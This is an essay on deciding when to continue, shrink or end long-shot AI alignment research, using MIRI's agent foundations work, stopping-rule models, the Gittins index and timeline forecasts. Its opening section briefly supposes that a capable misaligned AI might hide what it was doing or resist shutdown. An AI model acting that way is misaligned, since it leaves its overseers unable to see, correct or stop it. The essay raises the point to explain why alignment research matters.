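# When to Stop a Long-Shot Alignment Research Program

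## Long-shot alignment programs and the choice to end one

A long-shot research program is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, includes such programs, and some have run for years without producing a method that AI developers could use. The researchers, managers and funders of a long-shot program have to decide from time to time whether to continue it.

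*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as aligned with a person or group if it pursues the objectives that they intend to pursue. Alignment is difficult because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behavior rule by rule, and training can produce a goal that only resembles the intended one. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake did no harm, but a much more capable system with a wrong goal might hide what it was doing or resist shutdown. The report calls alignment an open scientific problem. Operators may still be able to contain a misaligned system with outside safeguards,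 as Uuk and colleagues point out, so alignment research competes for people and money with other ways of keeping AI under control.

### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment a few years later, after Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality. By MIRI's account, it worked on foundational mathematics from 2013 and added a more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, but by 2020 its leaders doubted that its research would produce useful results in time.

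Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what reasoning, decision and agency are, meant as groundwork for aligned AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued for it with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step a machine takes follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play ideally by laying out the tree of all possible continuations and working backward from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it a programmer would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence before anyone built a system smarter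 than its makers.

One of their research problems is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10 percent, but ordinary probability theory forbids this. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, the claim is a mathematical truth that follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of that sum. If the digit is not a 7, the same rule forces the probability to zero. The theory therefore fits only a reasoner who already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

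Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial solution that treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has an imaginary share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 30 percent will buy or sell the share at 30 cents. The reasoner meets their criterion if no trader using a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited sum. A reasoner who kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents would fail, because only about one share in ten would pay out and a trader could get rich by selling every time. If nobody has a quick way to predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

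The group found an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that the criterion implies many other desirable properties. This is real mathematical progress, but the group also called its account "ultimately impractical", and an AI developer cannot run the algorithm. It wastes computing resources and has no way to choose what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

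Another problem is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside it, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a leading mathematical model of an ideal agent, describes an agent like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, discards those that conflict with its observations, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. To do this, it has to be larger than any environment it considers. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. Such a model would also have to contain a complete model of Emmy, including the model itself.

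Knowing its own code can also lead a program to choose badly. In the five-and-ten problem, such a program may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose there is a proof of "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The program finds the proof and takes the $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can prove the statement.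 So the proof exists, and the program always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

### Why the odds are long

Agent foundations will succeed only if a compact theory of agency exists, researchers find it, they find it before the deadline, and developers can apply it to the systems they actually train. The deadline is the date after which a result would come too late to affect the first very powerful AI systems. If each of these four conditions had a 50% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the program would have a 1 in 16 chance of success.

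Estimates of how much time an alignment program has can change even when its mathematics has not advanced. Soares and Fallenstein assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. In the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median answer was nine years.

The field also gets little correction from experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), a researcher in the field, describes days of reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, during which an experiment never seemed necessary. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that building one to study it would be too dangerous. In a long reply, one reader objects that theories can be tested against humans and current AI models, and that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that proved useful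 and forget the rest. Another reader responded by citing Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments, and added that a low success rate means little without considering how valuable the successes were. That response is a fair defense of taking long shots, but a weaker defense of running no tests, since a team that runs none will seldom get a clear negative result.

Some funders accept such odds deliberately. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015. By July 2022, it had granted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more than $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on MIRI. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016)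 wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a high risk of failure, and he compared this to venture capital. Coefficient Giving still expects some of its grants to have no impact and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

The comparison to venture capital is weakest when a project ought to end. A company that never turns a profit eventually runs out of money and closes. Coefficient Giving (2025) observed that philanthropy has no comparable mechanism. A grant-funded program can last as long as some donor believes in it, so somebody has to decide to end it.

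### Stopping rules and the other options

A stopping rule specifies which observations, by which date, lead to ending or shrinking a program. One example is "Cut the team to two people if, by the end of 2028, nobody outside it has used one of its results to analyze a trained AI system", though this may be a bad rule. "Stop when the work no longer looks promising" does not qualify because it names neither an observation nor a date.

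Closing a program is the most drastic of the choices available:

- Continue at the present size.
- Shrink to a few people, who keep the skills alive and can notice if a new idea or a new kind of AI system improves the odds.
- Pause, with the records in order and a stated condition for starting again. The staff will find other jobs in the meantime, so a long pause can turn into an ending that nobody chose.
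- Change the approach and keep the problem. MIRI did something close to this in 2017, although it kept the older program running beside the new one.
- Move the work to another host, such as a university or a different nonprofit, if it still deserves support but no longer suits the organization that houses it.
- End the program and free its people and money for other work.

### Who is deciding

A researcher, a research director and a funder can agree on every fact about a program and still be right to choose differently, because they are making different decisions. The researcher decides where to spend one career. The director decides how to use an organization's staff, money and reputation. The funder chooses among many organizations and can ask whether anyone else would pay for the same work.

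Suppose that a program employs eight people and has a 2 percent chance of success, and that three people would have a 1.2 percent chance because the first few cover the most promising ideas. If one of the eight left, the chance might fall by perhaps a tenth of a percentage point. If she would be unusually good at some other kind of safety research, she should probably go, and her leaving would not mean that the program should end. For the funder, if nobody else works on the problem, withdrawing all support would reduce the chance to zero, while paying for three people would preserve more than half of it at three-eighths of the cost. The director has to decide whether those three belong in this organization. If most of their colleagues have turned to public policy, the organization may struggle to recruit mathematicians or judge their work, and the director could reasonably close the program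 there and help the three find another organization.

A funder has more reason to keep a small team in agent foundations than in most research areas. A funder who drops a crowded topic can expect others to continue the work, but Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because few people were working on them and because ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve them along the way.

MIRI's own change of course drew objections that reflect these differences of position. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its chief executive wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote, where she supported a short-term push on policy but said research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the longer run. A reader who replied to the update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment,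 too few for their lack of success to prove much. Both objections could hold even if the research had gone as badly as MIRI's leaders believed. Thiergart's objection is about what one organization does best, which is a question for its director. The reader was addressing how many attempts the whole field should fund, so a director could accept that argument and still decide that the next attempt should happen elsewhere.

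### Two errors that rarely come to light

A decision-maker can err by stopping a program that would have worked, which loses its benefits, or by continuing one that cannot work, which takes up years that skilled people could have spent achieving something elsewhere.

After a program closes, nobody can see what its members would have achieved had they stayed. If another team later solves the problem, that is some evidence that closing the program was a mistake, but the solution may rest on ideas the first team would never have had. The arrival of powerful AI would not settle the question either. Developers might make it safe with a different approach, which would leave open whether the abandoned one would have worked. If they failed, the abandoned research might not have changed the outcome.

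It is hard to tell when continuing a program is a mistake, because a hopeless program and a merely difficult one can look the same for a decade. Occasionally a proof distinguishes them. Demski and Garrabrant note that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. This permanently rules out one approach to a theory of uncertain mathematical reasoning, and logical induction meets a weaker standard instead. But such a theorem rules out only one precisely stated target, and nobody is likely to prove that agent foundations as a whole cannot help with alignment. The mistake is also hard to see because there is no record of the work the field's researchers would otherwise have done.

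## Comparing another year of work with its best alternative

Both errors come from misjudging one comparison: what another year of the program is worth, against what its people and money would achieve elsewhere. A simple model of the comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the program is workable, meaning that it would deliver its breakthrough if it ran for long enough.
- λ is the success rate, the chance per year that a workable program delivers the breakthrough.
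- V is the value of success.
- c is the opportunity cost of a year's work, the value that the same people and money would produce in their best alternative use.

An unworkable program never succeeds, so the chance of success in the coming year is about p times λ, and the year's expected value is pλV. Continuing makes sense while pλV is greater than c. The two are equal at the threshold

p∗ = c/(λV)

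and below it the people and money would do more good elsewhere.

In this model, looking one year ahead is enough, because a year without success can only lower p. If the coming year is not worthwhile, any later year that the program reaches without success will be worth even less. The argument fails for programs that produce informative partial results. If a year's work might yield a theorem that raised p from 4% to 30%, the year could be worthwhile even with p below the threshold, because the theorem would justify continuing the program.

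Economists call this kind of problem an exponential bandit. "Bandit" is an old nickname for a slot machine, and "exponential" describes the probability distribution of the wait for a success. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyzed a choice between a safe option with a known income and a risky one that pays lump sums at random times if it is good and nothing if it is bad. One of their examples is a health authority that divides patients between an established drug and a new one that may be far better or nearly useless. A lone decision-maker should switch permanently to the safe option once p falls to a cut-off. Their formula for the cut-off is longer than c/(λV), because a good option keeps paying after its first success and later payments count for less. The two formulas agree if V is the whole gain from a first success, including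 the later payments.

They mainly studied groups of players who can see one another's results. Suppose that a good risky option pays twice as much on average as the safe one, and that the discount rate equals the success rate. A lone player should stop when p falls to one in three. Five players who cared about their joint payoff would continue until p fell to one in seven, since all of them would learn from one player's success that the option was good. But if each cares only about its own payoff, each is tempted to leave the experiments to the others. When all five follow the same strategy, they stop at one in three, as a lone player would. Funders of alignment research can avoid this problem if each values a solution equally, whoever finds it. A funder who counts only its own grantees' successes will set V too low and stop too early.

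### What a year of work displaces

The opportunity cost, c, can differ greatly from the budget. A team might cost $2 million a year, but c is close to zero if its members would otherwise leave the field and the donor would spend the money on something useless. If the members would otherwise do excellent work on containing misaligned AI, c may be much higher than the budget.

V and c have to be in the same unit, such as a year of good work by one safety researcher on an established problem. A c of 5 then means that the team's members would produce as much in a year as five such researchers if the team disbanded. That could be true of a team of eight whose skills only partly transfer. A V of 1,000 means that success is worth 1,000 researcher-years.

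The opportunity cost, c, also changes over time. When a promising new line of safety research opens, c rises for everyone who could join it, and a program can fall below the threshold even if nothing has gone wrong inside it. The value of a program's by-products, such as training people who later do good work elsewhere, should be subtracted from c.

High stakes favor a long shot only to the extent that its alternatives do less to address them. Some supporters of long shots argue that the payoff is so large that stopping can never be right. Raising V alone from a thousand to a million would lower the threshold in the example below from 5% to 0.005%. But if V is enormous because the work might prevent a catastrophe, other safety research that might prevent the same catastrophe is enormously valuable too. Multiplying both V and c by a thousand leaves the threshold at 5%.

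### An example, and how far to trust it

Let V be 1,000, λ be 0.1 and c be 5. The threshold is then 5/(0.1 × 1,000), or 5%. If p starts at 20%, the program's first year is worth about 20 units, compared with 5 for the best alternative. Each year without success lowers the odds that the program is workable by a little under 10%, so they take about 15.6 years to fall from 1 to 4 (20%) to 1 to 19 (5%).

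Someone who follows this rule perfectly will still abandon some workable programs, because a workable program with this success rate has a 21% chance of producing nothing in 15.6 years. Keller and colleagues point out that such mistakes are part of the best policy and become rarer as the safe alternative becomes less rewarding.

Nobody can measure V or λ for an alignment program. The table shows how many years without success the same program should run before stopping if V, λ, or both are off by a factor of two.

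| | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 500 | 0 years | 8.1 years | 7.8 years |
| V = 1,000 | 16.2 years | 15.6 years | 11.4 years |
| V = 2,000 | 31.2 years | 22.8 years | 14.9 years |

Raising V always delays the stopping date, but lowering the success rate λ has two effects that partly cancel. It makes each year of work less valuable, and it also makes years without success weaker evidence against the program. With V at 1,000, halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 barely changes the stopping date. Halving it again, to 0.025, means the program should never have started.

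Modest errors can move the stopping date from today to three decades away, so the model cannot reliably tell anyone when to stop. It is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who both put λ at 0.05 may argue for months about the quality of a team's theorems when their real difference is that one values success four times as highly as the other. The model can also show how much someone's decision implies that success is worth. If a director thinks that p is 2% and λ is 0.05, and continues a program that uses 5 researcher-years a year, she is acting as if success were worth at least 5,000 researcher-years, and she can consider whether she believes that.

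### Shrinking before closing

The options so far have been to keep the whole program or stop it, but the first few researchers usually add more than the last few. Suppose the success rate is proportional to the square root of the team's size, so a quarter of the staff would have half the success rate. In the example, eight people have a λ of 0.1 and cost 5 a year, so two people would have a λ of 0.05 and cost 1.25.

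When p reaches 5%, the team of eight only breaks even, but a team of two would still produce an expected 2.5 units a year, twice what the two could produce elsewhere. The program should therefore compare what each additional person adds with what she could do elsewhere. With these numbers, the best team size is eight when p is 10% and two when it is 5%, and the last researcher should leave only when p drops below about 1.8%. Cutting the team also loses less than it seems to, because the smaller team may later reach ideas that the larger team would have tried this year.

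The argument fails if the team is too small. A mathematician working alone may have nobody to check her proofs or tell her that a definition is wrong. If two people achieve much less than half of what eight do, the program may have to close at a higher p than this calculation suggests.

### Choosing among several programs

A funder with several candidate programs needs to rank them, and ranking by average payoff can give the wrong order. Scully and Terenin (2025) illustrate this in *The Gittins Index* with a puzzle about boxes. An open box holds $10, and the player may open either or both of two closed boxes for $1 each. At the end she keeps the contents of only one box. Box A is equally likely to hold $14 or nothing. Box B has a one-in-five chance of holding $18 and is otherwise empty.

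Box A has the higher average and would be the better choice if she could open only one. Because she can open both, she should start with B, which gives her an expected $11.40 instead of $11.30. If she starts with A and finds $14, a one-in-five chance of gaining another $4 isn't worth the $1 fee to open B, so she stops and never learns whether B held $18. If she starts with B and finds nothing, she can still open A.

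The Gittins index gives the right order by matching each uncertain option to an equivalent certain amount. A closed box's index is the amount of money in hand at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. Box A's index is $12, because a half chance of gaining $2 just covers the $1 fee. Box B's is $13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining $5 also just covers the fee. The player keeps opening the box with the highest index until her money in hand exceeds every remaining index.

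In the stopping model, a program's index is pλV, the yearly value of certain alternative work that would be equally worthwhile. The example program's index starts at 20. If the same team could also work on a separate problem with an index of 8, it should stay with the first program until p falls to 8% and then switch, long before p would reach the 5% threshold.

The index gives the best order only under restrictive conditions, although Scully and Terenin show that it often does well outside them. The decision-maker must work on one option at a time, and the others must stay unchanged until she returns to them. A funder can break the first condition by paying for several programs at once. The second fails because a team without funding will scatter. A deadline also breaks it, because a long program loses value while it waits.

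### Working against a deadline

A deadline doesn't change the threshold for a program that needs only one more breakthrough. A result next year is worth V whether the deadline is two years away or twenty, so the program can reasonably run until the last day. Its overall chance of success still falls as the deadline approaches. If the program is workable and has a success rate of 0.2 a year, that chance is 86% with ten years left and 55% with four.

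The effect is much larger if the breakthroughs have to come in sequence. Let x be each stage's yearly success rate multiplied by the years remaining. The chance of finishing one stage in time is 1 − e^(−x), and the chance of finishing two is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x). The table gives the results for workable programs with a rate of 0.2 a year at every stage.

| Years left | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
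|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| 4 | 55% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% | under 1% |

If the first of several stages is useless on its own, its value depends on the chance that the remaining stages will be finished before the deadline. As that chance falls, V in the threshold formula falls and the threshold rises. Suppose V is 1,000, c is 5, p is 5%, and finishing the first stage would prove the program workable. A one-stage program should continue to the deadline. A two-stage program that has not finished its first stage should stop when about 3.6 years remain, and a three-stage program when about nine years remain. A deadline can therefore justify ending a theoretical program years in advance, even if the theory is as promising as ever. MIRI's leaders also made an argument based on a deadline when they ended their research.

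Agent foundations would have to pass through at least three stages: a sound theory of agency, a version of it that computers can run, and a way to apply that version to the systems that developers train. Hiring more people does little to shorten such a sequence. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord called this property serial depth and compared it to a skyscraper, where builders must finish one story before starting the next. Serial depth is a reason to begin early, though Ord was unsure how many years ahead. He also gave a strong reason to wait, because research done long before a danger arrives may address the wrong problem, or one that later tools would make easy. He thought that specific research done early might plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. As the deadline approaches, researchers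 can see the problem more clearly but have less time to complete the steps.

Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, worked out the best policy for someone in this position. In their model, an entrepreneur must reach a milestone before her funding runs out. She can work on her initial idea, which would solve the problem directly but may be fundamentally flawed, or she can look for a better idea, which she will find at a known average rate but must then turn into a product. Carnehl and Schneider call the first activity doing and the second thinking.

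With no deadline, an entrepreneur who is optimistic about her idea begins by doing, switches to thinking if it keeps failing, and never goes back. If she had a deadline but effort were no burden, she would think first, while there was still time to use what she found, and then do. When she has a deadline and effort is a burden, she may do, then think, then do again. She never has more than one period of thinking. In the second period of doing, which Carnehl and Schneider call a Hail Mary after the desperate long pass in American football, she returns to an idea she had good reason to doubt, because it is the only one that could still succeed in time.

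An alignment organization faces a similar choice between a doubtful method it could apply to current systems and a theory that might lead to a better one. If the model fits, the organization should leave theory before the deadline and may be right to return to a method it once put aside. The model also gives a reason not to postpone theory. In a version where a better idea leads to a product at a known rate, the entrepreneur is more likely to succeed if she leaves all the doing until the end. She often does some of it first anyway, because an early success would save her effort, and she never shortens this opening period when the deadline is longer.

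The analogy is weakest at the end. If the entrepreneur's Hail Mary fails, she loses only her effort, whereas an unsound alignment method could do harm if developers relied on it. Unlike alignment researchers, she also knows her deadline.

### When the deadline might fall

Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by more than two decades. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the forecasts with the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the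 group member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of an estimate, derived from a report by the evaluator METR, that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by Patel (2026). But Erdil also put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

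The latest dates come from a large panel surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events.

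There is some reason to discount the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In the panel's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Still, people who underestimate progress on such tasks can be right that replacing human workers will take decades, and a forecast that moved years earlier in three months could move back.

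These forecasts concern different events, and none is exactly the deadline for alignment research. Used as rough inputs, they give the following chances for workable programs that start now and have a success rate of 0.2 a year at every stage.

| Deadline (end of year) | Forecast | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | 18% | 2% |
| 2030 | Patel | 55% | 19% |
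| 2040 | Erdil's median | 94% | 77% |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, expert median | 99% | 95% |

Someone who is unsure which date is right should average the program's chances across the dates, because averaging the dates themselves makes success look too likely. If all four dates are equally likely, the two-stage program has a 48% chance of finishing in time. The average date is a little under eleven years away, and the program would have a 63% chance if it were certain to have that long. About nine-tenths of the 48% comes from the 2040 and 2050 deadlines, so a funder who pays for multi-stage theory now is mostly betting on a late deadline.

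That can be a sensible bet for part of a budget. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that planners should plan for the whole range of credible dates for transformative AI instead of choosing one. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He recommends some extra work on early dates, when the world will be least prepared, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone from hedging against an early arrival to betting on one. He lists foundational research among the activities that pay off only after several years. If most of the field is preparing for 2027 or 2030, a few people working on theory may add more than one would expect from their long odds.

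AI could also speed up the theory. If better tools raised the success rate of each stage from 0.2 to 0.5 a year, a two-stage program with four years left would have a 59% chance of success instead of 19%, the same as if it had ten years at the old rate. The same tools would make the researchers more productive elsewhere, so c would rise too. If λ and c rose by the same factor, the threshold for a one-stage program would not change. A multi-stage program would still gain, because it could complete more stages before the deadline.

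## What years without a solution show about a problem

In the stopping model, the probability that a program is workable falls with every year that brings no breakthrough. If that probability is p₀ at the start, then after t years without success it is

p_t = p₀·e^(−λt) / (p₀·e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

An example with 200 workable programs and 800 unworkable ones shows where the formula comes from. If λ is 0.1, about 126 of the 200 will succeed within ten years and 74 will not. A director whose program has produced nothing by then is running one of 874 unsuccessful programs, of which 74 are workable, so p has fallen from 20% to 8.4%. If λ is 0.02, only about 36 of the 200 will have succeeded, leaving 164 workable programs among the 964 unsuccessful ones, so p is still 17%.

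Ten years without success are therefore strong evidence against a program only if a workable program would probably have succeeded by then. The table adds a faster program and shows what the eleventh year would be worth, using the earlier example's values of V = 1,000 and c = 5.

| λ | Chance that a workable program succeeds within ten years | p after ten years without success | Value of the next year (pλV) |
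|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 17% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 8.4% | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 1.2% | 3.7 |

Only the program with a λ of 0.1 should continue. The fast program should have closed after about nine years, and the slow one should never have started, because even its first year was worth only 4.

### Counting effort instead of years

A problem can stay open for ten years while hundreds of people work on it or while nobody does, so t should measure effort in researcher-years rather than time, and λ should be the chance of success per researcher-year. If λ is 0.0005, ten years of failure by five people (50 researcher-years) lowers p from 20% to 19.6%, while ten years of failure by 500 people (5,000 researcher-years) lowers it from 20% to 2%.

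Lists of unsolved problems often leave out how much effort each has received. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Thomas Bloom's website marks as open or solved. In October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explained in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" there roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, many of the problems never attracted much attention and turned out to need only a modest effort, while others became central to whole subfields. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI models are very good at searching long lists for easy problems, a tedious job that people avoid.

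One remedy is to ask experts to estimate the effort. Contributors to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each one, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the most capable person for the problem would have to work on it full time to have an even chance of solving it, with answers ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. At a constant success rate, an even chance in ten years means a λ of about 0.07 a year for that person and less for anyone else. An alignment program could ask its own researchers the same questions. It should then count a beginner's first year, or a year that a senior researcher spends mostly raising money, as a fraction of a researcher-year.

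Failure is also weaker evidence that a problem is unworkable when everyone tries the same approach. Suppose 20 people each have a 10% chance of solving a workable problem. If their chances are independent, all 20 will fail only 12% of the time, and their failure lowers p from 20% to 3%. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Each person has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but all 20 will now fail 51% of the time, and their failure lowers p only to 11%.

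The same may be true of alignment. The reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update who thought too few people had tried original approaches added that many of those few made similar assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who took absolute rest for granted and spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light traveled. Their failure to find it was good evidence against the ether but poor evidence that the physics of light was beyond human understanding. A failed attempt can always mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard, and *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) builds this ambiguity into a model of research.

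### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The examples so far treat λ as known. Suppose instead that a workable program is equally likely to have a λ of 0.1 or 0.02. After ten years without success, p falls from 20% to 13%, and the chance that the program, if workable, has the lower λ rises from 50% to 69%. Both changes reduce the chance of success in the next year, which falls from 1.2% at the start to just under 0.6%.

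Someone with no idea of λ can use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any trials, all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each trial is a year, ten years of failure leave a 1 in 12 chance of success in the eleventh.

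That is much too optimistic for ambitious research. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied the rule to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and found that it gave a 50% chance of success in the field's first year and 91% within ten. The rule's answer also depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%.

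Under Sevilla and Erdil's correction, the chance of no success in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). After ten years of failure, the chance of success is therefore 9% in the next year and 50% in the next ten. They warn that the formula is still a poor guide when people had good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

Davidson deals with that case by choosing a lower starting chance. If the first year has a 1 in N chance of success, then after n years of failure the next year has a 1 in (N + n) chance. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 moves only to 1 in 110 after ten years of failure, because she expected those failures. For most long-shot programs, then, pessimism should come mainly from the estimate made before work began, and a decade without a breakthrough should add only a little.

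In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model in which each problem has a difficulty, D, and is solved once total effort reaches D. The model is meant for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. By his rough test, a problem qualifies if no tenfold range of effort has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

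For such a problem, a reasonable approximation is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. If people have already spent E without success, and the problem would take M at most, the chance that the next doubling of effort will solve it is

ln 2 / ln(M/E)

When M is 1,000 times E, this comes to 10%, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings and each is equally likely to be the one that works.

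If the first of those doublings fails, nine remain and the next has a chance of about 11%. Failure seems to make success more likely, but only because the formula assumes that M researcher-years would certainly be enough. In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt recommended multiplying the result by the chance that the problem is solvable at all. Suppose that this chance starts at 20%, and that a solvable problem would need between 5 and 50,000 researcher-years. The small and large groups from the earlier example would then face these prospects:

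| Effort spent without success | Chance that the problem is solvable | Chance that doubling the effort will solve it | Cost of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 researcher-years | 15.8% | 1.6% | 50 researcher-years |
| 5,000 researcher-years | 5.9% | 1.8% | 5,000 researcher-years |

Doubling the effort is about equally promising in the two cases but takes a hundred times as many researcher-years in the second. This is a good argument for giving a neglected problem another ten years, but a much weaker one for giving it another forty, because each researcher-year adds less as the total grows.

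The approximation fails if part of the work requires a known minimum amount of labor. If testing a theory of agency and applying it to trained systems would take at least 500 researcher-years of routine work, then the first 50 could not have produced a usable method, and their failure to do so is not evidence about the problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt also notes that researchers can often see that a solution is not close. Whatever the formula implies, nobody thinks another $100 spent on fusion today will produce a working reactor by tonight.

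### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Famous mathematical conjectures provide some data on how long hard theoretical problems stay unsolved. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled in any year and the average wait is 100 years. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal) uses a similar list updated in 2020 and reports a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year.

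If a workable alignment program had a success rate in this range, ten years without success would lower p only from 20% to 18% or 19%. But even a workable program would have just a 6–10% chance of success in the next ten years. Comparing a program's problem to a great conjecture may excuse its lack of results, but it also implies that the program is very unlikely to succeed by a deadline in the 2030s.

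The data are biased in both directions. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes waits look too short, and that very hard conjectures become famous, which makes waits look too long. Hisano and Sornette found signs that their list was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within a few years or decades. An estimate in *New Scientist*, based only on the waiting times of 18 solved problems, gave about a 50% chance that mathematicians would settle P versus NP by 2024. That problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Hisano and Sornette included open conjectures and got 41%. The problem was still open at the end of 2024, but this is weak evidence against either figure.

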